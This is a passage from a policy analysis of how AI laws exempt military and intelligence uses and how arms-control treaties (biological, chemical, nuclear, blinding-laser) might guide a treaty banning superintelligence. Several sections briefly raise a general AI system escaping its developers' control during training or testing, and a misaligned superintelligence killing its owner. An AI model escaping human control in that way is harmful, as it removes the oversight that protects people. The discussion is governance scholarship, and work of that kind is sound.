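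| Company also offers the adapted version to banks | Yes, for the company | The supply now has a civilian purpose |
| Ministry lends the adapted system to the police | Yes, for the police use | Law enforcement isn't an excluded purpose |
| An intelligence agency borrows it back to track foreign spies | No, for that use | National-security purpose |

The company's duties for its civilian model continue throughout. What the ministry does with its copy neither cancels them nor adds to them.

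The loan to the police is the difficult step. The recital makes the body that uses the system for the new purpose responsible for compliance, even if the use is only temporary, and the European Commission expects that body to verify compliance before it starts. The police might find this hard because nobody had to assess the adapted system under the Act while it served the ministry, and its training data may be secret. Besliu (2026), in *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, sees this move from military to civilian use as a gap in the law, while Europe is investing heavily in defence technology.

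The police's duties also depend on how they use the system. They may not use it to predict that a named person will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits. They may use it for live face recognition in public only for a few purposes, such as finding the victims of certain crimes or preventing a terrorist attack, and they need authorisation from a court or an independent authority. If they use it for something that the Act classes as high-risk, they could legally become its provider and take on a manufacturer's more demanding duties.

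Those high-risk duties aren't in force yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the category that includes most high-risk police uses, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The bans have applied since February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since that August. But a year after the bans began to apply, no authority had announced any action under them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. If the ministry lent its system today, the police would have to respect the bans but could wait another year before meeting the high-risk requirements.

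Legislators left the national-security exclusion unchanged in the Omnibus, which was the main chance so far to revise it. They amended two other paragraphs of Article 2, added one on overlapping product laws, and banned AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, but none of these changes affects what an army or an intelligence service may do.

### The critics and the Court of Justice

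Civil-society groups wanted the Act's safeguards to cover security work. EDRi's *EU AI Act needs clear safeguards for AI systems* (2022) presented proposals for this from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, supported by Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and several other rights organisations. ARTICLE 19, another supporter, argued that a law meant to set minimum common rules across the EU should apply to security work too. Statewatch, which monitors policing in Europe, has since complained of "a multitude of exemptions, exceptions and loopholes for security AI", including for AI used by police and border agencies, which the Act still formally covers.

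Some of the criticism overstates what the exclusion permits. Shortly before the Commission published its guidelines, Maggiore and colleagues wrote that police with national-security concerns could freely use AI surveillance on climate protests. The guidelines suggest otherwise, since they treat preventing threats to public security as law enforcement, which the exclusion doesn't cover. But they aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading. Until it does, a government that calls a protest movement a threat to national security can at least argue that the exclusion applies, and the people under surveillance may never learn that it made that argument.

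Governments mainly defend the exemptions with the legal argument in the recital, that the EU has no right to regulate what the treaties leave to its members. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital-rights lawyer who is critical of state algorithms, offered a separate defence. He told Maggiore and colleagues that he expects the exemptions to have little practical effect because constitutions and other national laws still protect people. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, answered that such oversight usually begins after the violation, and that the people affected are often badly placed to complain. Ekker's argument is reasonable for surveillance but much weaker for the development of very capable AI, because constitutional rights restrict what a state does to people and do little to limit which AI systems it trains.

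Two judgments of the EU Court of Justice on 6 October 2020 limit a government's ability to avoid EU law by invoking national security. One of them, *Privacy International*, concerned British security agencies that obtained communications data in bulk from telecoms companies. The Court held that EU privacy rules governed the companies' transfers and didn't allow a state to require general and indiscriminate transfer of the data. It ruled that a government's aim of protecting national security "cannot render EU law inapplicable".

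*La Quadrature du Net* dealt with French and Belgian rules that made companies keep such data. The Court was more permissive here, allowing a state to order general retention for a limited period if it faces a serious, genuine threat to national security that is present or foreseeable, and if a court or an independent body can review the order. The Court also held that the privacy directive covered obligations a state imposes on private companies, but not measures the state carries out by itself.

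The AI Act seems to clash with this case law because Article 2(3) makes no such separation. Vogiatzoglou writes in Verfassungsblog that the clause arguably contravenes the Court's reading of the treaties, which would prevail over the Act. A lawyer in the European Parliament's conservative EPP group told Maggiore and colleagues that Article 2(3) goes against every constitution and would let France buy data from Chinese government satellites.

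The 2020 judgments may prove less than these critics hope. They decided the scope of an existing privacy directive, and the AI Act is a new law whose scope is worded differently. EU legislators aren't obliged to regulate every private contractor who works for an intelligence service. The Court seems more likely to read "exclusively" and "national security" narrowly, and make a government justify its claim, than to strike the clause down.

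The judgments have a more certain effect through data-protection law, which still applies alongside the Act. If an intelligence service trains a model on customer records from a telecoms company, the AI Act may not apply, but EU privacy law still governs the company's role. An agency that uses only its own data, staff and computers is much freer. The case law therefore gives intelligence services a mild incentive to bring AI work in-house, as would a ban that covered only "companies".

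Vogiatzoglou expects the exclusion to matter less in practice than in politics. Security agencies often lack the money to develop AI without industry, and she argues that a supplier that wants both police and intelligence customers would need a compliant product and a separate one for national security, which might not be profitable. This may discourage companies from building non-compliant AI, but it doesn't limit how agencies use compliant AI. A supplier can sell one compliant product to both customers, as the recital allows, and the intelligence agency can then use it without observing the Act's limits on use.

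### Similar lines in the Council of Europe, the United States and the UN

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its own AI convention for signature in 2024. Article 3 excludes matters of national defence entirely. It also doesn't require a state to apply the convention to activities that protect its national-security interests, on the understanding that the state respects its democratic institutions and its obligations under international law, including human rights law. A state may still choose to apply the convention to its intelligence services.

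Vogiatzoglou finds the national-security provision particularly hard to justify because the European Convention on Human Rights, which the Council of Europe also oversees, has no such exclusion. A person whom an intelligence service wrongly targets with AI can still rely on that older convention. But like national constitutions, it protects individuals from harm, so neither convention would stop an army from training autonomous general AI.

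American federal rules treat "national security systems" separately. The statutory definition covers information systems that an agency or its contractor runs for intelligence, for making or breaking codes related to national security, or for commanding forces. It also covers their systems that are part of a weapon or critical to a military or intelligence mission. Routine business software, including logistics software, doesn't qualify merely by being critical to a mission, but it does qualify if the government protects it at all times under the procedures for classified information. An army's supply-planning agent might therefore become a national security system only once it is classified. Secrecy alone is less likely to satisfy the EU's test, which is based on a system's purpose.

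The White House budget office's current rules for federal agencies' use of AI, issued in April 2025 as memorandum M-25-21, exclude AI used as a component of a national security system. The Biden administration had issued a separate framework for those systems in October 2024. It prohibited some uses, such as unlawfully suppressing free speech, and required risk assessments and human oversight for others, with waivers available. The framework's status has been less certain since January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order that led to it and told officials to review actions taken under that order.

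Under a separate framework of this kind, security agencies follow rules set by the executive that commands them, and a president can change those rules without Congress. The 2024 framework also dealt with particular uses and set no limit on how capable a system could be. A tool-only law that left national security systems to similar rules would in effect exempt them, unless it also wrote its capability limit into those rules.

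The UN General Assembly adopted a simpler exclusion in August 2025, when it created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and an annual dialogue between governments on how to govern it. Both cover only the non-military domain. States discuss military AI elsewhere, including in the long-running talks on autonomous weapons. The panel can study how general AI might escape human control, but not a defence ministry's project to build it. Many intelligence agencies are civilian bodies, so "non-military" doesn't clearly exclude them, though they are unlikely to give the panel much to study.

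### The Paris Call does not mention armies

The most recent summit text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, has no military or national security exclusion. Governments and companies signed it on 9 November 2026. It commits policymakers, researchers and developers to common methods for evaluating frontier models, to accountability and to sharing information about serious incidents. The risks it lists include cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and loss of control. The text in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) doesn't contain the words "military", "defence" or "national security".

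Some of the commitments, read literally, could cover an army. The call affirms responsibility for "all actors in the AI ecosystem", and frontier developers promise to be able to shut their models down, including "during training and internal use". A defence ministry that trained a frontier model would be a developer in the ordinary sense, but the call doesn't define the term, and the developers who signed are companies. National authorities set or recognise the safety standards, so each government would decide what its own laboratories had to meet. Signatories also promise to publish only the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations, which would let a ministry withhold nearly all its findings.

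The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments as signatories, and the Dutch version, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also adds "verification" to the areas in which signatories want urgent results. Neither version provides for inspectors. The signatories include two nuclear powers, France and the United Kingdom, that have not said whether the call applies to their armed forces.

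## How do arms-control treaties treat the armed forces of their own members?

Arms-control treaties routinely cover their members' armed forces, since those forces hold the weapons. The EU AI Act excludes defence and still matters to banks, employers and hospitals, but a Chemical Weapons Convention that excluded armies would have bound almost nobody. In arms-control treaties, the state itself makes the commitment, as it does in the draft treaty on superintelligence by Scher and colleagues.

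Most of the treaties' exceptions depend on what a state is doing rather than on which part of the state is doing it. A military laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine, and a navy may burn uranium in a submarine's reactor. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the same draft treaty, Scher (2025) uses arms control to show that governments have accepted comparable limits before. He doesn't claim an AI treaty would be routine, and he lists several ways the comparison fails.

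### Biological weapons: a purpose test without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. An earlier treaty, from 1925, had prohibited only the use of such weapons, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Members of the 1972 convention also promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain them.

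Under the Biological Weapons Convention, whether a flask of bacteria counts as a weapon depends on why a state has it. Article I bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The drafters needed this allowance because nobody can develop an anthrax vaccine without anthrax. An army's vaccine laboratory may therefore keep a few vials, but not a tonne of dried spores. Article I separately bans weapons and delivery equipment designed for hostile use, with no exception for protective purposes.

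The convention has no inspectorate. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the convention, joined it, and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that made vaccines and other medical products as a cover for weapons work. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme, at Biopreparat and in the defence ministry's laboratories, and they turned anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores that killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western scientists argued for years about whether to believe them. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had been responsible.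 A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

Outsiders learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme mainly from defectors. One of them, Ken Alibek, had been deputy director of Biopreparat. He later wrote that he had assumed the Americans had a secret programme too, until he toured their former weapons sites in 1991 and found nothing. The lack of inspections made it easy for Moscow to cheat and prevented the United States from proving to people like Alibek that it had ended its programme.

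The protective allowance made the Soviet programme easier to hide, because it made laboratories, fermenters and dangerous germs look normal. The programme was still illegal on any reading of the allowance.

American work in the following decade came much closer to violating the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001 *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from equipment that anyone could buy. The government said both projects were defensive because they were meant to show what an enemy could do. Some arms-control specialists said that the convention's ban on delivery equipment has no defensive exception. In the same year Washington rejected a draft inspection protocol for the convention, partly because inspectors might learn secrets about the biodefence work that the convention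 allows.

Security agencies would certainly argue for a similar allowance in an AI treaty, and they would have a serious case: it would let a defence ministry build a forbidden system to learn how to defend against it. But the biological rule relies on limiting quantity. A gram of anthrax is enough for vaccine research and far too little for a war, whereas a single copy of a trained model contains the full capability, and its owner can run as many more copies as the available chips allow. Drafters could limit training compute instead, but a laboratory doing protective research would then need permission to exceed the limit that the treaty sets for everyone else.

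### Chemical weapons: what counts as law enforcement?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, doesn't exempt armies, and it has inspectors. Members promise never to develop, make, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and they had to declare and destroy the ones they owned.

Article II, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) publishes in full, treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. Paragraph 9 of the article permits:

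- industrial, agricultural, research, medical and other peaceful purposes;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military purposes that have no connection with chemical weapons and don't depend on toxicity as a method of warfare;
- "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes".

The military item on the list is much narrower than it sounds. An air force may store hydrazine, a very poisonous rocket fuel, for propulsion, but may not put it in a shell to poison people. The list does not give armies general permission to do whatever defence requires, unlike Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, which roughly does so for AI systems.

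The law-enforcement exemption has caused the most trouble. In their editorial *New Technologies and the Loophole in the Convention*, Meselson and Robinson (1994) pointed out that the Chemical Weapons Convention never defines law enforcement, or says whose law counts, where it applies, or who may enforce it. For law enforcement other than riot control, the convention rules out the chemicals in Schedule 1, which includes the nerve agents, but doesn't list which others a state may use. States must disclose which riot-control agents they hold, but they needn't name their other law-enforcement chemicals.

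Meselson and Robinson gave the example of a state that owns artillery rounds filled with CS, a common tear gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids the use of riot-control agents "as a method of warfare", and police forces don't normally use artillery. The state could still keep the rounds by saying that they were for law enforcement.

A minority of the states negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention wanted its law-enforcement exception to protect uses of disabling chemicals beyond ordinary policing. Others wanted to limit the exception to domestic law enforcement, which would have excluded uses like that of CS tear gas in the Vietnam War. One state also needed to protect its practice of executing prisoners with toxic chemicals. Facing a deadline in August 1992, the negotiators settled on compromise wording that each side could read in its own way. The American statute that implements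 the convention, as OpenJurist prints it, expressly counts "imposition of capital punishment" as law enforcement.

In 1994, Meselson and Robinson feared that police interest in new incapacitating chemicals would eventually lead to their use in combat. In October 2002, Russian special forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants held more than 800 hostages. Over 120 of the hostages died, most of them from the gas. Russia could plausibly classify a hostage rescue in its own capital as law enforcement. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did not decide until December 2021, by 85 votes to 10 with Russia opposed, that spraying chemicals of this type as an aerosol is inconsistent with the law-enforcement purposes the treaty permits.

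Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have also long disagreed about the use of tear gas near a battlefield. The United States has maintained since 1975 that its forces may use riot-control agents in some defensive situations in war, such as rescuing downed pilots or controlling rioting prisoners. Several allies read the convention more strictly. The United States nevertheless accused Russia in 2024 of using tear gas to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of their trenches, a use that is hard to defend on any reading of the convention.

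Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have a good compliance record on declared stocks and a worse one on secret stocks. By July 2023 they had destroyed, under inspection, all of the more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents they had declared, including the American and Russian armies' stocks, the two largest in the world. But UN and OPCW investigators found that Syria, which joined in 2013 and gave up the stockpile it declared, dropped sarin on Khan Shaykhun in 2017. Britain accused Russian military intelligence of using a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018, less than a year after Russia had announced that its stocks were gone. Both governments denied the accusations rather than claiming that the attacks served a purpose the treaty permits.

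Two features of the Chemical Weapons Convention would be useful in an AI treaty, its handling of private industry and its general definition of a chemical weapon. Scher distinguishes AI from nuclear weapons because AI is dual-use and mostly built by companies, whereas governments own nuclear weapons. Chemical companies make pesticides and medicines from substances that could also go into weapons, so the convention has member states regulate the companies and open the relevant plants to inspection. As Meselson and Robinson note, the general definition covers even chemicals that nobody has invented yet. A fixed compute cap, by contrast, would allow more capable AI each time training methods improve.

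The purpose test works badly for AI. A nerve agent in an artillery shell is strong evidence of what its owner wants it for, but a general AI agent trained to plan supplies looks much the same as one trained to plan an invasion, and may well be the same one. A law-enforcement exception would be especially risky, because a state that trained such an agent for its police could later give it to its army.

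Inspectors also can't confirm that a ministry has deleted its last copy of a model, whereas they can watch an incinerator burn a tank of mustard gas. Scher and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by allowing continued use of existing models. This helps because anyone can already download models that exceed the proposed limit for new training. They put the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that of gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

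### Nuclear weapons: two classes of state and a clause for submarines

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the armed forces of five members. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China may keep nuclear weapons because each had exploded one before 1 January 1967. In return, they promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, the checks the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to confirm that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons.

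In the preamble to its safeguards agreement, the UK government (2018) noted that states without nuclear weapons have undertaken to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. As a nuclear-armed state, Britain has no such duty and accepts inspections voluntarily.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had to exempt the five states that already had nuclear weapons, since none of them would have agreed to give up its arsenal in 1968. Nuclear weapons have spread less than many people expected then. Nine states have them today, while President Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 or 20 would within a decade or so. But the five still have their arsenals, and non-nuclear members complain about this at every review conference.

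Some non-nuclear members also cheated. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study for the US Congress, describes how Iraq ran a large covert weapons programme, some of it near the research sites that IAEA inspectors were visiting to check what Iraq had declared. In 1992 the inspectors also found that North Korea was hiding information about how much nuclear material it had produced.

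A less well-known exception applies to the non-nuclear members. The treaty forbids them nuclear weapons but not submarine reactors, which are military but aren't weapons. These reactors can run on highly enriched uranium, which can also be used in a bomb. *Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* (Federation of American Scientists, 2017) explains that the negotiators of the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, added paragraph 14 to accommodate submarine propulsion. Italy was then interested in a nuclear-powered naval transport and, by one account, the Netherlands wanted nuclear attack submarines, but neither country built such vessels.

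Paragraph 14, in the copy of the agreement that FAS reprints, works as follows:

1. The state tells the IAEA about the military activity. It confirms that the material isn't under a promise of purely peaceful use, and that nobody will make explosives from it in the meantime.
2. The state and the IAEA agree on an arrangement, which identifies as far as possible the period or circumstances in which safeguards won't apply.
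3. The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the unsafeguarded material.
4. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to a peaceful activity.

The IAEA must agree to the arrangement, but its agreement covers only procedural matters such as timing and reporting, and must not involve "approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". The agency therefore knows how much uranium the navy has received, but has no right to learn what the navy does with it.

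The exemption from safeguards was meant to protect military secrets. VCDNP (2021), a paper from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, mentions the design of naval reactors and their fuel, the range between refuellings and the movements of submarines. It argues that exempting military material generally would defeat the purpose of the treaty. Member states still wanted a quick procedure. According to VCDNP (2023), the head of the IAEA had suggested that its Board of Governors approve each arrangement, but the committee that negotiated the text argued against this because the treaty doesn't prohibit non-explosive military uses.

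The clause went almost unused for half a century. The Arms Control Association's *The Australia-UK-U.S. Submarine Deal* says that only Canada had invoked it, in the late 1980s, and that Canada gave up its submarine project before concluding an arrangement. The exception has therefore been neither abused nor properly tested.

The first real test is AUKUS, the 2021 pact under which Britain and the United States are helping Australia to replace six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones. Australia formally requested an arrangement in March 2023 (IAEA, 2024), and the talks were still going on in June 2026 (Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, *Agenda item 11*, 2026). Meanwhile, the IAEA has visited sites in Australia and taken environmental samples. According to an earlier statement by the same mission, an agreement between the three partners, in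 force since January 2025, forbids any transfer of nuclear material or equipment until the arrangement exists.

China objects to AUKUS at nearly every meeting of the IAEA's board. The AUKUS partners reply in the FCDO's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026) that the drafters foresaw naval propulsion, and that the IAEA may negotiate directly and confidentially with a member. They also promise that the finished arrangement will go to the board for "appropriate action", which leaves open whether the board could refuse it. InDepthNews reports that the three partners at first claimed the authority to set the standard themselves, but relented after international criticism.

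China has nuclear submarines and, as a nuclear-weapon state, can fuel them without any such arrangement. That makes its position a bit awkward, but doesn't make the worry unreasonable. Australia has a very good non-proliferation record and the material will be under unusual scrutiny, but the next applicant may have a worse record and still ask for the same terms.

South Korea is already the next applicant. The Korea Times reported in September that the country had notified the IAEA that it wanted to begin consultations on its planned submarines (*IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement*, 2026). On 18 November China's ambassador told the IAEA's board that all member states should decide how the agency monitors submarine fuel. The US State Department answered that the agency already has the authority to negotiate (Alaska Native News, *US backs IAEA authority to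 negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*, 2026). On 19 November officials in Seoul said that the IAEA's first report on the project was positive and that it confirmed the country had met its reporting duties (Jung, *IAEA gives positive assessment of S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine project*, 2026).

An AI treaty could include an exemption like paragraph 14, allowing a navy to take a declared number of chips out of monitored data centres for a declared period without revealing what it ran on them. This would protect real secrets, such as how well the navy can track foreign submarines, but it would be far more dangerous than the nuclear exemption. Inspectors can measure returned reactor fuel and estimate whether any is missing, but counting returned chips would not show what they had computed.

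Ten thousand H100 chips at half their full speed would pass 10²⁴ FLOP, the training limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, in a little over two days. A navy that borrowed these chips could train a model past the limit, return every chip on schedule, and keep the model.

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty is a different kind of precedent, because it divided states into two classes only after five countries already had the bomb. No country has superintelligence, so all of them could still forgo it on equal terms. If one government built it first, a later treaty would probably have to accept that government's possession of it, much as the 1968 treaty did with the five nuclear powers.

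### Blinding lasers: illegal to use, legal to develop

The international ban on blinding lasers is a protocol to a 1980 convention on conventional weapons. States adopted it in Vienna on 13 October 1995, according to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), written by a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross. The ban is a rare case of governments banning a weapon before any army had used it widely.

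The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons bars its members from using or transferring laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision, whether that is the weapon's only combat function or one of several. Members may still develop, produce and stockpile such weapons. The protocol does not ban other military lasers, including rangefinders, target designators and lasers that attack optical equipment. These may blind people by accident without breaching the ban, though the Federation of American Scientists notes that members must take all feasible precautions against it.

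The major armies accepted the protocol because it allowed other lasers. Nine months before its adoption, an American delegate, Michael Matheson, had told a preparatory meeting that a ban would create difficulties for "the legitimate use of laser technology on the battlefield". Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* contrasts his statement with the final text, which lets armies keep using lasers against optical and electronic systems. The United States changed its position once the wording was narrow enough to allow the lasers it wanted to keep.

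Members seem to have complied well, and there is no well-documented case of a member's army deliberately blinding enemy troops with a banned laser. The Pentagon cancelled a rifle-mounted laser at about the time of the Vienna meeting, although the protocol wouldn't have stopped its development. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the protocol has no inspectors and armies had cheaper ways to disable soldiers.

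The ban on blinding laser weapons is the worst of these treaty models for a tool-only proposal. Lasers blind people only when they are used, so a ban on use deals with most of the danger. An autonomous general system could cause harm before any army officially used it, because it might escape its developers' control during training or internal tests. A ban on use and transfer would leave both training and testing legal. The phrase "specifically designed" would be just as unhelpful, since a general system isn't designed for any specific purpose.

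### Do armies only give up weapons they don't want?

The best objection to all these precedents is that states mostly gave up weapons they had little use for. When President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, his advisers thought them unreliable, and he had nuclear weapons for deterrence. Poison gas works poorly against troops with masks and suits, and blinding lasers were of marginal military use. Armies valued nuclear weapons most, and the states that had them wrote an exemption for themselves.

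Advanced AI looks at least as hard for states to give up as nuclear weapons. An intelligence service could use one general system to break into networks, translate intercepts, write software and plan operations, so it would lose far more by giving up AI than the US Army lost by giving up anthrax. Commercial interests add to the pressure to keep AI. Scher compares the market for CFCs, the ozone-destroying chemicals that governments phased out under the Montreal Protocol, at about $10 billion, with the stock-market value of the chip company Nvidia, at $4 trillion. The size of a market and the value of a company aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is enormous on any measure.

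Scher replies that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over an enemy, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner too, so a government that understood this would have no reason to want one. This is a strong reply if he is right about the danger, but generals would have to believe it. The Soviet programme is a discouraging precedent, because plague and smallpox can also spread back to the country that releases them, and Soviet planners went ahead anyway. The reply also covers only superintelligence, so an agency might accept it completely and still want a weaker general agent that it expected to control.

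Armies don't have to fear a weapon or think it useless to give it up. They have given up weapons they valued when a rival gave up the same ones and both sides could check. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, including some of their newest, while each side's inspectors watched. The treaty lasted about three decades, until the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile.

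The second reply seems better for AI, but it works only for things that inspectors can count. Missiles are easy to count because they are large and separate. AI chips are smaller, but a big training run needs thousands of them in one place and a great deal of electricity. Trained models and research ideas are far harder to count. A treaty could therefore set a fairly credible limit on the hardware that armies use for training, but a promise not to keep a copy of a forbidden model would depend on trust, as the promise not to make germ weapons did in 1975.

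## Can a ban on superintelligence bind a state's own military and intelligence services?

A treaty that binds a country also binds its army and intelligence services. A domestic ban may well not cover them, because American and British courts presume that a statute does not apply to the government unless the legislature clearly meant it to. Careful wording can fix that. Holding a government to the ban after it changes its mind is much harder, because the government commands the services, decides whom to prosecute and can leave the treaty.

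### A state answers for its spies

The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) sets out when a country is responsible for what its people do. The articles were written by a UN body of lawyers and aren't a treaty, but international courts treat the central ones as binding custom. Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ counts as an act of the state, whatever the organ's function or rank. An intelligence service is a state organ just as a tax office is. If the service secretly trained a forbidden model, the country would be in breach even if its foreign ministry knew nothing of it.

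A state would probably still be responsible if its defence ministry hired a contractor to train a banned model, because Article 8 treats private conduct as the state's own when the state in fact instructs, directs or controls it. The government also couldn't avoid responsibility by blaming a rogue unit, because Article 7 covers state organs that exceed their authority or disobey orders. An ally that knowingly lent its data centre for the work would also be responsible under Article 16, provided it had joined the treaty too.

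Article 27 in Trans-Lex's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969* (1969) also bars a party from invoking its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty. The United States never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary international law. So if Congress passed a ban that covered only companies, and the Pentagon then trained a model above a treaty's cap, the United States couldn't cite the statute as a defense.

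A state that broke the ban might plead necessity, most likely by arguing that a rival was about to build superintelligence first. The International Law Commission made this plea very hard to win. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other parties or of the international community. If superintelligence is as dangerous as the treaty's supporters think, the state's own project would fail the last condition. A state that contributed to the emergency, for instance by racing, can't plead necessity.

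A state has a much better excuse if it can prove that a rival cheated. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention lets any innocent party suspend a treaty for itself if another party's serious breach "radically changes the position of every party", and disarmament treaties are the standard example. A country with good evidence of a rival's secret superintelligence project could therefore probably start its own lawfully.

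### Withdrawal and security exceptions

Most arms-control treaties also let members leave. Under Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It must describe those events to the other members and the UN Security Council, but it doesn't need their agreement. The biological and chemical weapons conventions have similar clauses.

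Only North Korea has used the withdrawal clause in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It gave notice in March 1993 and suspended the notice a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it needed only one more day to complete its withdrawal. The other members have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid. North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006.

A hundred thousand H100 chips running at half their full speed would take about 23 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the training limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. A government that already had the chips for permitted work could therefore wait out the three months' notice and still have a forbidden model within four months of announcing its withdrawal. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could build one quickly. They estimate that it might take a decade or more if the world dismantled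 its AI chips and the factories that make them, but they chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI. An open withdrawal would at least warn everyone else, unlike a secret project.

A US president can probably withdraw from a treaty without Congress. In 2019 Congress required 120 days' warning before any notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. The Trump administration gave notice in May 2020 without waiting, and the Justice Department later concluded that the requirement was unconstitutional.

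Trade treaties can let a state set aside its obligations for security reasons without withdrawing. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, in listed circumstances that include war "or other emergency in international relations". Governments long argued over whether anyone else could review such a claim. A World Trade Organization panel first ruled on the question in April 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods from crossing Russian territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia replied that the panel had no power to review its security decisions, and the United States supported that reading.

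The panel disagreed, holding that it could decide for itself whether an emergency existed. A member may define its own essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith, and its measures must be at least plausibly connected to those interests. Russia still won, because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 were plainly an emergency and the transit limits weren't an implausible response.

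An AI treaty with a security exception like the WTO's would hardly restrain an army, because almost any military AI project has a plausible connection to national security. The exception would be even broader if its drafters left out the list of circumstances in which it applies. A state that loses a case may also refuse to accept the ruling. In December 2022, WTO panels rejected the American claim that tariffs on steel and aluminium were a security matter, and the United States refused to accept the rulings.

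The main weapons treaties have no exception to their central bans for military or intelligence services, but a government can try to add one in domestic law. When Congress implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, it let the president refuse an inspection of any American facility if the inspection might threaten national security. The convention gives no such right, so a refusal could be legal under American law and still breach the convention.

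### American statutes have to name the government

Joining a treaty doesn't necessarily change what American officials may do under American law. The International Court of Justice had told the United States to review the convictions of Mexicans whom police hadn't informed of their right to consular help, but in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the U.S. Supreme Court held that this ruling wasn't enforceable federal law. Texas executed José Medellín that August. Brooklyn Law School's *Treaty Research Guide* quotes the general rule that treaties "are not domestic law" unless Congress has implemented them by statute or the treaty itself conveys an intention to be "self-executing". Provisions that aren't self-executing still bind the country internationally, as the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* explains, but they create no rights or duties that an American court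 will enforce.

An AI treaty would therefore need a statute, and courts presume that the word "person" in a statute excludes the government. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Return Mail, Inc. v. United States Postal Service* (2019) traces this presumption partly to the Dictionary Act, which defines common words for all federal statutes. The Act's definition of "person" includes individuals, companies, partnerships and societies, but not the federal government. Courts may depart from the presumption only on "some affirmative showing of statutory intent to the contrary".

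That showing is hard to make by implication. The patent laws in the case used "person" at least 18 times, sometimes plainly including the government and sometimes plainly excluding it, and the justices refused to infer anything from the mixed usage. The Postal Service argued that the presumption was strongest where including the government would make it liable, as a ban would. Adding the words "or entity", as Sanders and Casar do in the summary of their bill, might or might not overcome the presumption.

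Congress faced the same problem with chemical weapons. Section 229 of the federal criminal code, *Prohibited activities*, makes it a crime for "any person" knowingly to develop, produce, stockpile or use a chemical weapon. Federal agencies are exempt only when they hold or transfer weapons "pending destruction", which the army needed to do while it disposed of its old stocks. The exemption does not let agencies make new weapons.

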